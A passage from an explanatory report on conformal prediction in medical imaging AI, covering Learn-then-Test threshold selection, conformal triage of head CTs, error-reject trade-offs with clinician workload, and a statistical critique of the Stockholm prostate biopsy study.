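| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

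These are numbers of certain predictions, so the number of patients needed is larger. At a referral rate of 60%, getting 299 certain predictions takes about 750 patients. If the claim concerns only {malignant} results, and one patient in ten gets such a result, getting 299 of them takes about 3,000 patients.

These sample sizes are also minimums. A program with a true certain-error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of making 299 predictions without an error. A hospital that expects this rate should plan for a much larger sample and allow for a few errors.

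The earlier test result was 19 errors in 610 certain predictions, a measured rate of 3.1%, but by the same calculation the true rate could be as high as about 4.5% at 95% confidence. The calculation does not apply to the 14 errors in 600 on the validation set, because the hospital chose that pair for its low error count.

### Learn-then-Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to search many thresholds and still obtain a guarantee. For each candidate threshold, the method tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit. A candidate passes only if the validation data give strong evidence against this hypothesis.

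For the certain-error rate, the evidence comes from the certain predictions alone. If a pair makes k errors in m certain predictions, the test calculates the probability of k errors or fewer when the true rate equals the limit. This is a p-value for a pair of thresholds and has nothing to do with the conformal p-value of a diagnosis. For four pairs from the grid and a limit of 2.5%, the results are:

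| Minimum confidence | Minimum credibility | Errors among certain predictions | p-value of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 2 of 400 | 0.0025 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 3 of 420 | 0.0067 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6 of 442 | 0.074 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 14 of 600 | 0.46 |

The pair of thresholds selected in the search has a p-value of 0.46. A program with a true error rate of exactly 2.5% would do this well nearly half the time, so the data provide little evidence that the actual error rate is below that limit.

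The hospital also has to allow for the number of pairs it tests. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing δ, the accepted risk that at least one unsafe pair passes, by the number of pairs. With δ at 5% and nine pairs, each p-value must be at most 0.05/9, or 0.0056, and only the first pair in the table passes. For a limit of 1%, the correction raises the number of error-free predictions required from 299 to 517.

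Fixed-sequence testing lets the hospital test each pair of thresholds at the full 5% level without correcting for the number of pairs. The hospital orders the pairs before it looks at the validation data, for example from strictest to loosest, then tests them in that order and stops at the first failure. This is safe because an unsafe pair can pass only if the first unsafe pair in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most 5%. In the example, the first two pairs pass and the third fails, so the hospital can use the second, which gives 420 certain predictions and 580 referrals.

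The ordinary search referred 400 patients, so the guarantee adds 180 referrals per 1,000 patients. More validation data would reduce this number. With ten times as many patients and the same error rates, the third pair would also pass. The pair with 14 errors in 600 still would not, because its error rate of 2.3% is too close to 2.5%.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the passing pairs have true error rates within the limit. The hospital can therefore use the same validation data to pick the passing pair with the fewest referrals. That pair's measured error rate can still be below its true rate by chance, so a test set remains useful for estimating the true rate.

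This guarantee differs from the conformal one, which holds on average over possible calibration sets. Learn-then-Test keeps the classifier and calibration set fixed, so its guarantee applies to the program that the hospital will run. It assumes that validation patients and future patients are independent draws from the same population. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) states that the method works for any pre-trained model, however poor. With a poor model, though, there may be no pair that passes.

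With two thresholds, the best order for fixed-sequence testing is often unclear. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest learning an order from a separate part of the data, or passing the error allowance of each successful pair on to its neighbors in the grid. They tried the second approach on photographs of ten kinds of object. One threshold flagged unfamiliar images and could wrongly flag at most 5% of ordinary ones. The other determined the size of the prediction sets, which could miss the true label for at most 1% of the remaining images. The chosen thresholds broke a limit in 10% of the repeated trials, the most allowed with δ at 10%. They also flagged more than 99% of images from a different collection.

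*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) cites a newer method by Zhiyuan Wang and colleagues for controlling errors among accepted predictions. A leading machine learning conference accepted their paper on the method in 2026.

### Conformal triage at Mass General Brigham

In *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (2024), Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues applied Learn-then-Test to head CT scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. They used an existing network that detects bleeding inside the skull and had turned out to also recognize other serious abnormalities, such as tumors. The network gives a probability for each slice of a scan, and a second step combines these into one score per patient.

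Conformal triage uses two cutoffs to divide patients into three groups. Scores above the upper cutoff mean high risk, scores below the lower cutoff mean low risk, and scores in between are uncertain. The method is designed to guarantee a minimum positive predictive value (the share of high-risk scans that are abnormal) and a minimum negative predictive value (the share of low-risk scans that are normal). Despite its name, it does not compute conformal p-values or prediction sets.

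To set the upper cutoff, the program starts at the strictest value and moves down in small steps. At each step it calculates an upper confidence limit on the share of high-risk scans that are normal, and it stops before this limit exceeds the target. It sets the lower cutoff in the same way. Each cutoff can miss its target with probability δ. To keep the probability that either one misses within δ, a user can allow δ/2 for each.

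The local data were 9,122 consecutive scans. Text-matching software extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports, and a senior neuroradiologist checked them. The researchers used 3,000 of these scans to set up the method and tested it on the rest, and also on 827 consecutive scans that a neuroradiologist with over 30 years of experience had examined closely. They do not report splitting the 3,000 scans between fitting the combining step and choosing the cutoffs. If they used the same scans for both, the guarantee does not strictly apply.

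For comparison, the hospital had a rule that a neuroradiologist had designed by hand. It called a scan high-risk if at least three slices had a probability of 0.9 or more, and low-risk if at most one slice was above 0.6. The table compares it with three ways of combining the slices, for targets of 90% (high-risk) and 95% (low-risk):

| Test scans | Method | High-risk scans that were abnormal | Low-risk scans that were normal | Uncertain |
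|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from reports | Isotonic regression | 90.9% | 94.2% | 3.1% |
| | Logistic regression | 91.4% | 94.7% | 4.8% |
| | Thresholding | 91.7% | 96.3% | 18.9% |
| | Hand-designed rule | 70% | 96% | 14% |
| Labels from close examination | Isotonic regression | 100% | 87.3% | 4.2% |
| | Logistic regression | 97.9% | 89.3% | 8.2% |
| | Thresholding | 100% | 94.2% | 23.3% |
| | Hand-designed rule | 92% | 94% | 17% |

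Conformal triage succeeded most clearly in the high-risk group. The hand-designed rule's positive predictive value was 92% on one set of scans and 70% on the other, while all three versions of conformal triage met the 90% target on both.

The calibrated method did less well on the low-risk group, where it missed its 95% target in several tests, although Angelopoulos and colleagues write that it met its targets at every setting. On scans from the same collection, two of the three versions fell slightly short. On the closely examined scans, all three missed the target, and with logistic regression 10.7% of the patients classified as low-risk had an abnormality, about twice the 5% maximum.

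Some of the paper's headline figures also disagree with its tables. The paper reports that 14% of scans were uncertain with logistic regression at targets of 90% and 95%, but its tables give 4.8% and 8.2% for that setting. The tables do show 13.9% for the closely examined scans with both targets at 95%, but only 89.3% of low-risk scans were normal in that case. The paper's most favorable claim is that both predictive values were 95% or more with only 4.9% of scans uncertain, but in the corresponding table row, 87.3% of low-risk scans were normal.

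Another headline result is that there were only 8 false positives, compared with 233 under a single cutoff with the same negative predictive value. False positives fell from 45% to 5% of high-risk scans, so the high-risk group must have shrunk from about 520 scans to about 160. Of the roughly 360 scans that left the group, about 130 were truly abnormal. Most of the 360 presumably moved to the uncertain group, where a radiologist would have to sort them out.

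A 95% target for the low-risk group is also less demanding than it sounds. At least one in ten scans in the larger collection was abnormal, so a program that called every scan low-risk would be right about 90% of the time. Meeting the target means roughly halving that program's error rate.

Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the shortfall on the closely examined scans to the labels. Routine reports miss some abnormalities, so some of the 3,000 local scans labeled "normal" were probably abnormal. This led to a lower cutoff that looked safe by those labels. Thresholds set on labels from reports limit how often the program's predictions differ from the reports, so a disease the radiologists missed does not count as an error when the program misses it too.

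## Trading errors against clinicians' workload

Each choice of thresholds gives a hospital one certain-error rate and one referral rate. An error-reject curve plots the certain-error rate against the referral rate for many thresholds, so the hospital can see how many extra reviews a lower error rate would require.

### The error-reject curve

The hospital draws the curve by running the program on its validation patients at many values of ε. Each value gives one point on the curve. The horizontal axis shows the share of patients whose set does not contain exactly one diagnosis, and the vertical axis shows the share of wrong predictions among the other patients. When ε is close to 0, nearly every set contains both diagnoses and the program refers nearly everyone. As ε rises, more patients get a single diagnosis and the curve moves left. At large values of ε, many sets are empty and the curve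 turns back to the right.

As ε increases, the referral rate may start to rise again while it is still far from zero. In the earlier example, biopsy A has a single-diagnosis set for ε from 0.02 to 0.42, biopsy B from 0.20 to 0.30, and biopsy C from 0.01 to 0.03. No ε lies in all three ranges, so the program always refers at least one of the three biopsies. The nearest-case test by Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues had a minimum referral rate of about 60% for the same reason.

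Two values of ε can also give the same referral rate but different error rates. The program refers one biopsy in three at both ε = 0.025, where it is certain about A and C, and ε = 0.25, where it is certain about A and B. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues recommend the smaller ε, which they say always has the lower error rate. It did in their test, but this is not a general rule. If the program is wrong about most unusual biopsies like C and right about most ambiguous ones like B, the larger ε has the lower error rate. With pooled calibration and one minus the probability as the score, the choice makes no difference, because at either ε the program refers the patients whose leading probability is lowest.

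Setting a minimum confidence for forced predictions avoids the turn in the curve, but tied scores can still make some referral rates impossible to achieve. Johansson and colleagues saw this when they used the raw probabilities of single decision trees, which gave many credit applications a probability of exactly 1. The accepted predictions were 91.4% accurate whether they aimed to reject 50%, 70% or 90% of cases, because no cutoff can separate tied cases.

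Referring more patients does not always reduce errors either. On a dataset about software defects, the precision of random forests fell from 77.7% to 74.3% when the rejection rate rose from 70% to 90%. The right-hand end of a curve is also based on few predictions. With 1,000 validation patients and a referral rate of 90%, only 100 certain predictions remain, so each error changes the certain-error rate by one percentage point.

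### When a review is worth its cost

The curve lists the options, and costs decide between them. By Chow's rule, applied to measured error rates instead of scores, reviewing a borderline group of patients pays if

error rate in the group > cost of a review / cost of an error

The group consists of the patients whose predictions would become certain if the hospital loosened its thresholds by one step. In the earlier grid, with a minimum credibility of 0.10, lowering the minimum confidence from 0.99 to 0.95 raised the number of certain predictions from 400 to 600 and errors from 2 to 14. The 200 added predictions therefore included 12 errors, a rate of 6%. Lowering the minimum confidence again to 0.90 added 130 more, of which 19 were wrong, a rate of 14.6%.

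If an error is ten times as bad as a review, the highest acceptable error rate is 10%. The hospital should then accept the predictions for the 200 patients and refer the 130 for review. The overall error rate at the loosest setting is below this limit, at 4.5%, only because it averages the 130 borderline patients with 600 easier ones.

Missed cancers and false alarms have very different costs, so the hospital should apply the rule to each separately. Suppose a review costs €50 and a missed cancer €50,000. A false alarm costs €250, because the hospital repeats the test before it treats anyone. The 200 borderline patients might divide like this:

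| Borderline result | Patients | Errors | Error rate | Refer if above | Cost of reviews | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {benign} | 120 | 2 missed cancers | 1.7% | 0.1% | €6,000 | €100,000 |
| {malignant} | 80 | 10 false alarms | 12.5% | 20% | €4,000 | €2,500 |

The hospital should refer the {benign} results and act on the {malignant} ones, even though the {malignant} results are wrong more than seven times as often. The hospital therefore needs a separate threshold for each predicted diagnosis.

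Showing that {benign} results meet the 0.1% limit would take about 3,000 of them with no missed cancers, by the earlier 3/m guide. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) presents a conformal method aimed at severe errors and tests which limits the data can support. The method could confirm a limit of 5% overall in two of three medical imaging settings, but it could not confirm 1% in any. The datasets contained so few severe cases that even zero errors would have been too little evidence after the correction for testing many claims.

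German breast screening provides real figures for the same trade-off. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. A commercial program that did not use conformal prediction tagged the least suspicious mammograms as "normal", but radiologists still read them. In the group whose radiologists used the program, it tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. The radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women for further tests and found 20 cancers.

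That is one cancer for about 7,700 examinations. At 39 seconds each per examination, the average measured for this group, two radiologists together spend nearly 170 hours reading to find one cancer. They also recall about 94 women who do not have cancer. The burden of review thus includes false alarms as well as the reviewers' time.

### Errors along the whole pathway

The cost rule above assumes that a review corrects every error. Clinicians make mistakes too, so the error rate of the whole pathway is

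unchecked errors + referral rate × clinicians' error rate on referred patients

The next table applies this to the three settings from the grid, with invented figures for the clinicians:

| Setting, per 1,000 patients | Unchecked errors | Patients referred | Clinicians' errors on them | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians see everyone | 0 | 1,000 | 34 (3.4%) | 34 |
| Confidence at least 0.99 | 2 | 600 | 30 (5.0%) | 32 |
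| Confidence at least 0.95 | 14 | 400 | 26 (6.5%) | 40 |
| Confidence at least 0.90 | 33 | 270 | 22 (8.1%) | 55 |

Only the strictest setting produces fewer errors than clinicians working alone. The clinicians' error rate rises from 3.4% to 8.1, even though they judge each patient as before, because the program now handles the easy patients. An auditor who compared their error rates before and after the program was introduced could wrongly conclude that they had become careless.

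The table's figures can also be used to correct the cost rule for clinicians' errors. For the 200 patients between the first two confidence settings, the program makes 12 errors (6%) and the clinicians make 4, so referring these patients prevents 8 errors (4%). If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, referral is worthwhile only when it lowers the error rate by more than 5 percentage points. The original rule would therefore refer these patients, but the corrected rule would not. When clinicians make more errors than the program on a group, referring it costs money and adds errors.

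### Cases saved and hours saved

Cases that are hard for the program tend to be hard for people too. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave members of the public classification tasks. Participants who worked without help were slower and less accurate on cases for which the program would have produced a large prediction set.

Referred cases therefore take longer than average. If the program handles a share a of the cases, which would have taken clinicians t₁ seconds each, and the remaining cases take t₂ seconds each, the share of reading time saved is

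a × t₁ / (a × t₁ + (1 − a) × t₂)

In the German study, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Removing the tagged examinations, which made up 59.4% of the total, would have saved 46% of the reading time. With the same reading times, a 75% cut in cases would save 64%. Part of the difference in reading times may be due to the tag itself, which the radiologists could see. Without it, they might have taken longer to read the normal images, and removing those images would then save more time.

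Extra work later in the pathway can reduce the saving further. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* estimates the effect of replacing one of two radiologists with a program in breast screening. The share of cases with disagreements that need another human opinion would rise from 3.3% to 12.3%. If settling a disagreement takes as long as an ordinary reading, the work per case falls from 2.033 readings to 1.123, a saving of 44.8%. If it takes four times as long, the saving is 30.0%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated a similar replacement with a different program and found a 32% reduction in reading time.

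Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) calculated in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* that reading screening mammograms takes up only 9% of the working time of radiologists at Norwegian breast centers. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would reduce this to 4.5%, saving the work of about 3.3 full-time radiologists across the country. But if the AI raised the share of women recalled from 3.2% to 5.5%, the additional examinations would outweigh this saving by taking the work of 4.6 radiologists.

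Flagged cases can be quick to review. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a program that selected 12.4% of cases for an additional human review. About 90% of these reviews took no longer than a routine reading, and the reviewers dismissed over half of the cases after looking at the women's earlier mammograms. A hospital should therefore time its own referred cases before it promises to save clinicians time.

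### Conformal values and a plain cutoff

A hospital could also refer every patient whose highest predicted probability is below a cutoff, without computing p-values. If there are two diagnoses, calibration is pooled, and the nonconformity score is one minus the probability, then requiring minimum confidence and credibility is equivalent to using such a cutoff, so the error-reject curve is the same apart from ties.

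The conformal ranking is slightly coarser than a ranking by plain probability. With the twenty calibration cases from the earlier example, every biopsy with a leading probability above 0.85 has a confidence of 0.952, so biopsies at 0.86 and 0.99 tie in the conformal ranking but not in the plain one.

Johansson and colleagues compared the two approaches at equal rejection rates. These are the averages for random forests over ten datasets, with the accuracy that each method estimated in brackets:

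| Cases rejected | Raw probability | Platt-scaled probability | Conformal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.8% (93.6%) | 91.6% (91.2%) | 91.2% (91.3%) |
| 70% | 93.8% (96.4%) | 93.2% (92.5%) | 93.3% (93.4%) |
| 90% | 96.0% (98.8%) | 94.4% (94.0%) | 95.3% (95.3%) |

Selecting predictions by raw probability gave slightly higher accuracy, probably because the forests could train on the cases that the conformal method sets aside for calibration. The conformal method's advantage was again that it provides an estimate of its accuracy. A hospital with a validation set can get much the same benefit by setting a cutoff on the raw probabilities and counting the errors among the validation predictions above it.

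Class-conditional calibration does change the ranking. Take one biopsy with a probability of 0.80 for "malignant" and another with 0.80 for "benign". Pooled calibration gives both predictions a confidence of 0.905. With class-conditional calibration, the "malignant" prediction has a confidence of 1 − 1/11, or 0.91, because no benign calibration case scores 0.80 or more. One malignant calibration case does, so the "benign" prediction has a confidence of 1 − 2/11, or 0.82. A "benign" result therefore needs a higher probability to reach the same confidence, because the program has given some malignant biopsies very low probabilities of cancer. Using a separate probability cutoff for each predicted class could achieve the same effect.

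With three or more possible diagnoses, confidence depends on the probability of the second most likely diagnosis, which a cutoff on the highest probability ignores. A classifier can also assign a high probability to a diagnosis for an unfamiliar image. Catching such images requires either a score based on other information, such as the distance to known cases, or a separate detector used alongside the cutoff.

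Improving the classifier can move the curve more than changing how the program expresses uncertainty. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on hospital discharge notes to predict outcomes such as death within seven days. They added a penalty for confident mistakes and another that pulls each patient's predicted risk towards the death rate among patients with similar notes. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the predicted risk is 50%. With two outcomes, entropy ranks patients from most to least uncertain in the same order as the probability of the more likely outcome would. The method is not conformal and has no coverage guarantee.

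They then plotted workload curves by sorting the patients by uncertainty, letting the model handle the most certain ones, and counting the missed deaths per 1,000 patients in that group. Over most of the range, CURA missed fewer deaths than the alternatives for the same share of patients handled automatically. The area under its curve of error rate against share of patients handled was 0.002, compared with 0.008 for the same model without the added penalties. Only 0.88% of the patients died within seven days, so predicting survival for everyone would score about 0.009, barely worse than the model without the penalties.

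CURA's safety measure also needs careful interpretation. It counts a patient who died as falsely reassured if both the uncertainty, measured as entropy, and the predicted risk were below 0.1. An entropy below 0.1 corresponds to a predicted risk below about 1.3%, so even a patient with the average risk of 0.88% counts as certain to survive. Wang and colleagues used past records from a single center, and no clinician judged the patients whom the model would have referred. Their workload curves therefore include only errors on patients the model would not have referred, and leave out any errors clinicians would have made on the rest.

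### Simulated reviewers

Some studies fill this gap with simulated clinicians, and the results depend heavily on how these behave. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extremes, an "expert verifier" who always finds the true label if it is in the prediction set and a "random guesser" who picks any label from the set with equal probability.

In the earlier example of 1,000 biopsies, the program made 50 unchecked errors and referred 600 patients whose sets contained both diagnoses. The expert verifier would get all 600 right, for a pathway error rate of 5%. With the same program, the random guesser would get about 300 wrong, for a rate of 35%.

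Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, use a more realistic model, in which experts must choose a diagnosis from the prediction set. Suppose an expert who sees a cancer would, without the set, call it malignant 80% of the time, benign 15% and inflamed 5%. If the set excludes "inflamed", the researchers assume the expert chooses between the other two in the same ratio as before, and so is right 80/95, or about 84%, of the time. If the set excludes "malignant", the expert is certain to be wrong.

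On data that included real people's answers, the simulation suggested that the system would reduce experts' errors by about 80%. But those people had answered without seeing prediction sets. The result depends on the assumption that removing an option does not otherwise change how a person chooses, and a doctor who sees a short list from a computer may well judge its options differently.

### Evidence from real people

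Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) interviewed four clinicians at a large hospital system, two of them radiologists, about how they might use such predictions, in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*. One use was to rule out a dangerous condition. Doctors need a scan to exclude bleeding in the brain before they give a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug, because the drug would make the bleeding worse. The program must therefore miss very few bleeds, even if it raises more false alarms.

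The other use, which the paper calls "rule-in", was to sort emergency department patients so that those with critical conditions get attention first. One clinician imagined a doctor with 20 patients who could send three of them home without waiting for the radiologist, because their chance of any abnormality was very low. This doctor would act on a "normal" result, so the more serious error is again a missed disease.

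One clinician said of the display, "Don't overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or 87%," and suggested categories such as "highly confident" and "uncertain" instead. Two clinicians thought that in some situations the program should not show low-confidence predictions at all. These views come from four interviews, which cannot show whether such changes would improve clinicians' decisions.

Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomized experiment, though not with clinicians. In the main part, 450 members of the public identified objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. Each person received no help, the three labels a program ranked most likely, or a conformal prediction set whose size varied with the difficulty of the case. The researchers set up the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often.

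Participants with conformal sets were more accurate than those with three fixed labels on all three tasks (59.1% against 55.4% for emotions), but they were not consistently faster. The program alone was more accurate than people with conformal sets on two of the three tasks, including emotions, where it scored 67.2%. For some kinds of object on which the program did badly, people who saw its sets did worse than people without help.

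Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single label. In a hospital that refers only uncertain predictions, clinicians would never see those cases. If there are only two possible diagnoses, a referred patient's set cannot narrow the choice and serves only as a warning. The gains in this experiment are therefore weak evidence of how well clinicians would do on referred patients.

With more diagnoses, the set can work as a shortlist, but the shortlist may be poor. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets for images of cervical cells with the labels several experts had given each image. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely classes, which a reviewer would have to spend time dismissing.

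*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that it is still unclear how prediction sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty, such as calibrated probabilities. A direct test would randomly assign radiologists to work with or without a conformal prediction system and compare their accuracy and decision times. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) lists such a trial among the steps needed before its own system could enter clinical use.

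## The Stockholm prostate biopsy study

In 2022, Henrik Olsson of Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm, Kimmo Kartasalo and colleagues published *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, an early large test of conformal prediction on medical images. The article reports enough raw counts for readers to recompute its error rates and check its claim of 99.9% confidence.

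### Design

The training biopsies came from STHLM3, a prostate cancer screening trial of men aged 50 to 69, held in Stockholm between 2012 and 2015. Each man in the study contributed several biopsies, thin cores of tissue taken with a needle. One experienced pathologist, Lars Egevad, graded nearly all of them, so a prediction usually counts as correct if it matches his assessment.

The classifier has two groups of 30 neural networks. The first group classifies small patches of the image as benign or malignant, and the second grades how abnormal the malignant patches look. A set of decision trees then combines the results into a probability of cancer and of each cancer grade.

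Olsson and colleagues fitted this classifier on a proper training set of 6,951 biopsies from 1,069 men. The calibration set held 837 biopsies from 123 other men, 471 of them benign and 366 with cancer. They used class-conditional calibration and describe no separate validation set for choosing the confidence level. There were six test sets:

| Test set | Biopsies | Benign | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
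| 1 | 794 | 55% | Only the patients |
| 2 | 87 | 0% | Grades from 23 specialists |
| 3 | 449 | 20% | Scanner |
| 4 | 330 | 33% | Scanner and laboratory |
| 5 | 1,220 | 71% | Scanner, laboratory and pathologists |
| 6 | 179 | about 60% | Rare kinds of tissue |

### Familiar biopsies

The first test set is the easiest, with biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as the training data. At the 99.9% level, the results for detecting cancer were:

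| Prediction | Benign (440) | Cancer (354) | All (794) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and right | 315 | 303 | 618 |
| Certain and wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncertain | 125 | 50 | 175 |
| Errors of the classifier alone | 4 | 10 | 14 |

All 175 uncertain sets contained both diagnoses, and the referral rate was 22% (175 of 794). The article's headline figure of 1 error in 794 (0.13%) is the rate of unchecked errors. The certain-error rate is 1 in 619 (0.16%), which is close to the headline figure because most predictions were certain. The single error was a missed cancer, so 1 of the 316 {benign} results was wrong (0.32%) and all 303 {cancer} results were correct.

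One error is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.004% to 0.90% for 1 error in 619 certain predictions, and from 0.003% to 0.70% for 1 in all 794 biopsies. The program may therefore meet its 0.1% target or make several times as many errors. Showing that the certain-error rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 certain predictions without an error, nearly five times as many as the study had. The intervals also treat the biopsies as independent, but they came from only 123 men, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

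Olsson and colleagues compare their 0.1% error rate with the 2% reported for pathologists. The comparison is biased in the program's favor, because pathologists also have to diagnose the difficult biopsies, and the program did not diagnose 175 of them.

If a reviewer is always right, the pathway makes 1 error instead of 14 and requires 175 reviews, or about 13.5 per error avoided. If the reviewer is wrong on 2% of the referred biopsies, the pathway makes 3.5 more errors and requires about 18 reviews per error avoided. If the reviewer is wrong on 7.4% (13 in 175), the pathway does no better than the classifier alone. The study did not measure the reviewer's error rate on referred biopsies. The researchers assumed expert accuracy on these biopsies in an example that combined the program with human review, and the AUROC rose from 99.7% to 99.9%.

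The referral rate of 22% also overstates the work saved. A patient with cancer needs a grade before doctors can plan treatment, so the 303 certain {cancer} results still require a pathologist or a reliable grading program. Only the 316 {benign} results, 40% of the biopsies, could skip review altogether. And because the 175 referred biopsies were spread among 123 men, a pathologist might still have to open the files of many men whose other biopsies were certain.

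### Rare tissue

The sixth test set contained 108 benign mimics, which are harmless changes that resemble cancer, and 71 cancers of unusual types. The classifier's training data included little or no tissue of these kinds.

| Prediction | Benign mimics (108) | Rare cancers (71) | All (179) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and right | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| Certain and wrong | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Uncertain | 106 | 37 | 143 |
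| Errors of the classifier alone | 34 | 10 | 44 |

The article reports the three errors as 2% of cases. They make up 8.3% of the 36 certain predictions, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 22%. This 8.3% error rate is about 50 times the rate among certain predictions on familiar biopsies.

The program made certain predictions for only two benign mimics, and it wrongly called both cancer. Both were Cowper's glands, which are small normal glands near the prostate. It output {benign} only once in this test set, and that was also wrong, since the tissue was a cancer that resembles shrunken benign tissue. Of its 35 {cancer} predictions, 33 were correct.

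With perfect reviewers, referral would still cut errors from 44 to 3. This would take 143 reviews, or 3.5 for each error avoided, which is a far lower ratio than on familiar biopsies. But these tissues are also hard for pathologists, so the assumption of perfect reviewers is weakest here.

The program's output also did not show the reviewer that the tissue was unusual. Olsson and colleagues describe an empty set as the typical sign of a case unlike the training data, but none of the 179 sets was empty. Rare tissue got the same output, {benign, cancer}, as 22% of ordinary biopsies. If 1% of biopsies were of rare types, the program would refer about 2,260 out of 10,000 biopsies, and only 80 of those would be rare.

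### Was it really 99.9%?

The calibration set was too small for the 99.9% confidence level. A standard conformal p-value cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases used, so the minimum was 1/472 (0.21%) for "benign" and 1/367 (0.27%) for "cancer". Both are above 0.1%, so the program could not have excluded either diagnosis for any patient and would have referred all 794 biopsies. Even pooling the 837 calibration cases would have left the minimum at 0.12%.

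Yet the program gave each of 619 biopsies a single diagnosis, so it cannot have used the standard formula. The article describes the p-value as the proportion of cases with more extreme scores, without the standard formula's plus one, so the p-value can be zero.

The other common p-value formula, which breaks ties at random, doesn't explain the results. With 366 calibration cancers, it could exclude cancer at ε = 0.1% only when the random number between 0 and 1 was 0.367 or less. At most about 37% of benign biopsies would have received the set {benign}, but 72% did.

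Without the plus one, the possible p-values for "cancer" are 0, 1/366, 2/366 and so on, and only 0 is below 0.1%. The program therefore excluded "cancer" when no calibration cancer fitted worse than the new biopsy, and excluded "benign" when none of the 471 benign calibration cases did. Any setting from 99.8% to 100% would have produced the same 794 prediction sets. Even at 100%, the program would have excluded diagnoses, and no method can guarantee that such exclusions are never wrong, so the setting does not describe the error rate.

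The correct guarantee is that the program keeps the true diagnosis for about 99.7% of cancers and 99.8% of benign biopsies. If there are no ties, a new cancer has a 1 in 367 chance of being the worst-fitting of the 367, and a new benign biopsy has a 1 in 472 chance. Apart from ties, the standard formula at ε = 0.3% would give exactly the published prediction sets. Every count in the tables therefore still holds if "99.9%" is replaced with "99.7%", which allows three times as many errors.

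The observed results are still valid because they are counts of what the program did on the test biopsies, whatever formula it used. The study found one error among the 794 biopsies, which is consistent with either level. We would expect about 1.9 errors at the corrected rates and about 0.8 at 0.1%.

Even the corrected guarantee has two weaknesses. First, it is an average over possible calibration sets, and whether this program excludes cancer depends on the single worst-fitting of its 366 calibration cancers. If the cases were independent, about one calibration set in 20 would produce a program that wrongly excludes cancer for more than 0.8% of cancers. Second, the cases were not independent, because the 837 biopsies came from 123 men. In the extreme case where all of a man's biopsies looked alike, the set would amount to 123 cases, and the smallest ε it could support would be 1/124, or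 0.8%.

The researchers had enough biopsies to reach the minimum of 999 per diagnosis in the calibration set. Moving 633 cancers and 528 benign biopsies there from the proper training set would have left 5,790 for training. Their code and anonymized demo data are public as *heolss/Conformal_analyses*, described as a way to replicate the main tables, so others can test the effect of adding the plus one.

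### Cancer grades

Grading is harder than detection because pathologists often disagree. The International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP) scale runs from 1 (least aggressive) to 5. Olsson and colleagues tested conformal prediction of these grades on the 354 cancers in the first test set, using much lower confidence levels than for detection. They included 67% because specialists had defined a consensus grade as one on which two-thirds of a panel agree. The calibration set, though small, was large enough for these levels, since even the 24 calibration cases of grade 5 are enough to exclude that grade at any ε of 4% or more.

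| Setting | Wrong | Empty set | One grade, correct | Several grades, one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 117 (33%) | – | 237 (67%) | – |
| 67% | 98 (28%) | 10 (3%) | 174 (49%) | 72 (20%) |
| 80% | 62 (18%) | 7 (2%) | 132 (37%) | 153 (43%) |
| 85% for grade 1, 67% for the others | 70 (20%) | 6 (2%) | 168 (47%) | 110 (31%) |

The guarantee held at the 67% and 80% confidence levels. If empty prediction sets count as errors, the program missed the true grade for 30.5% of cancers at the 67% level, within the 33% limit, and for 19.5% at the 80% level, within the 20% limit.

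The results are much less encouraging for a hospital that acts only on single grades. The "wrong" column does not separate single grades from sets of several grades that miss the true one. If all the wrong sets held a single grade, the certain-error rate would be 36% at the 67% level (98 of 272) and 32% at the 80% level (62 of 194), compared with 33% for the classifier alone. The rates are lower if some of the wrong sets held several grades, but the published counts do not show that the program could identify which of its grades were right.

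At the 67% level, conformal prediction also increased the errors for grade 1, the most common grade. The classifier alone got 26 of these 172 cancers wrong (15%), while conformal prediction got 49 wrong (28%). Class-conditional calibration at 67% leaves out the true grade for about a third of the patients in each grade, even where the classifier could do better. The researchers therefore raised the level for grade 1 to 85%, which cut its errors to 20 (12%). They present this mixed setting as a response to the first results and tested it on the same 354 cancers, so the improvement needs confirmation on new biopsies.

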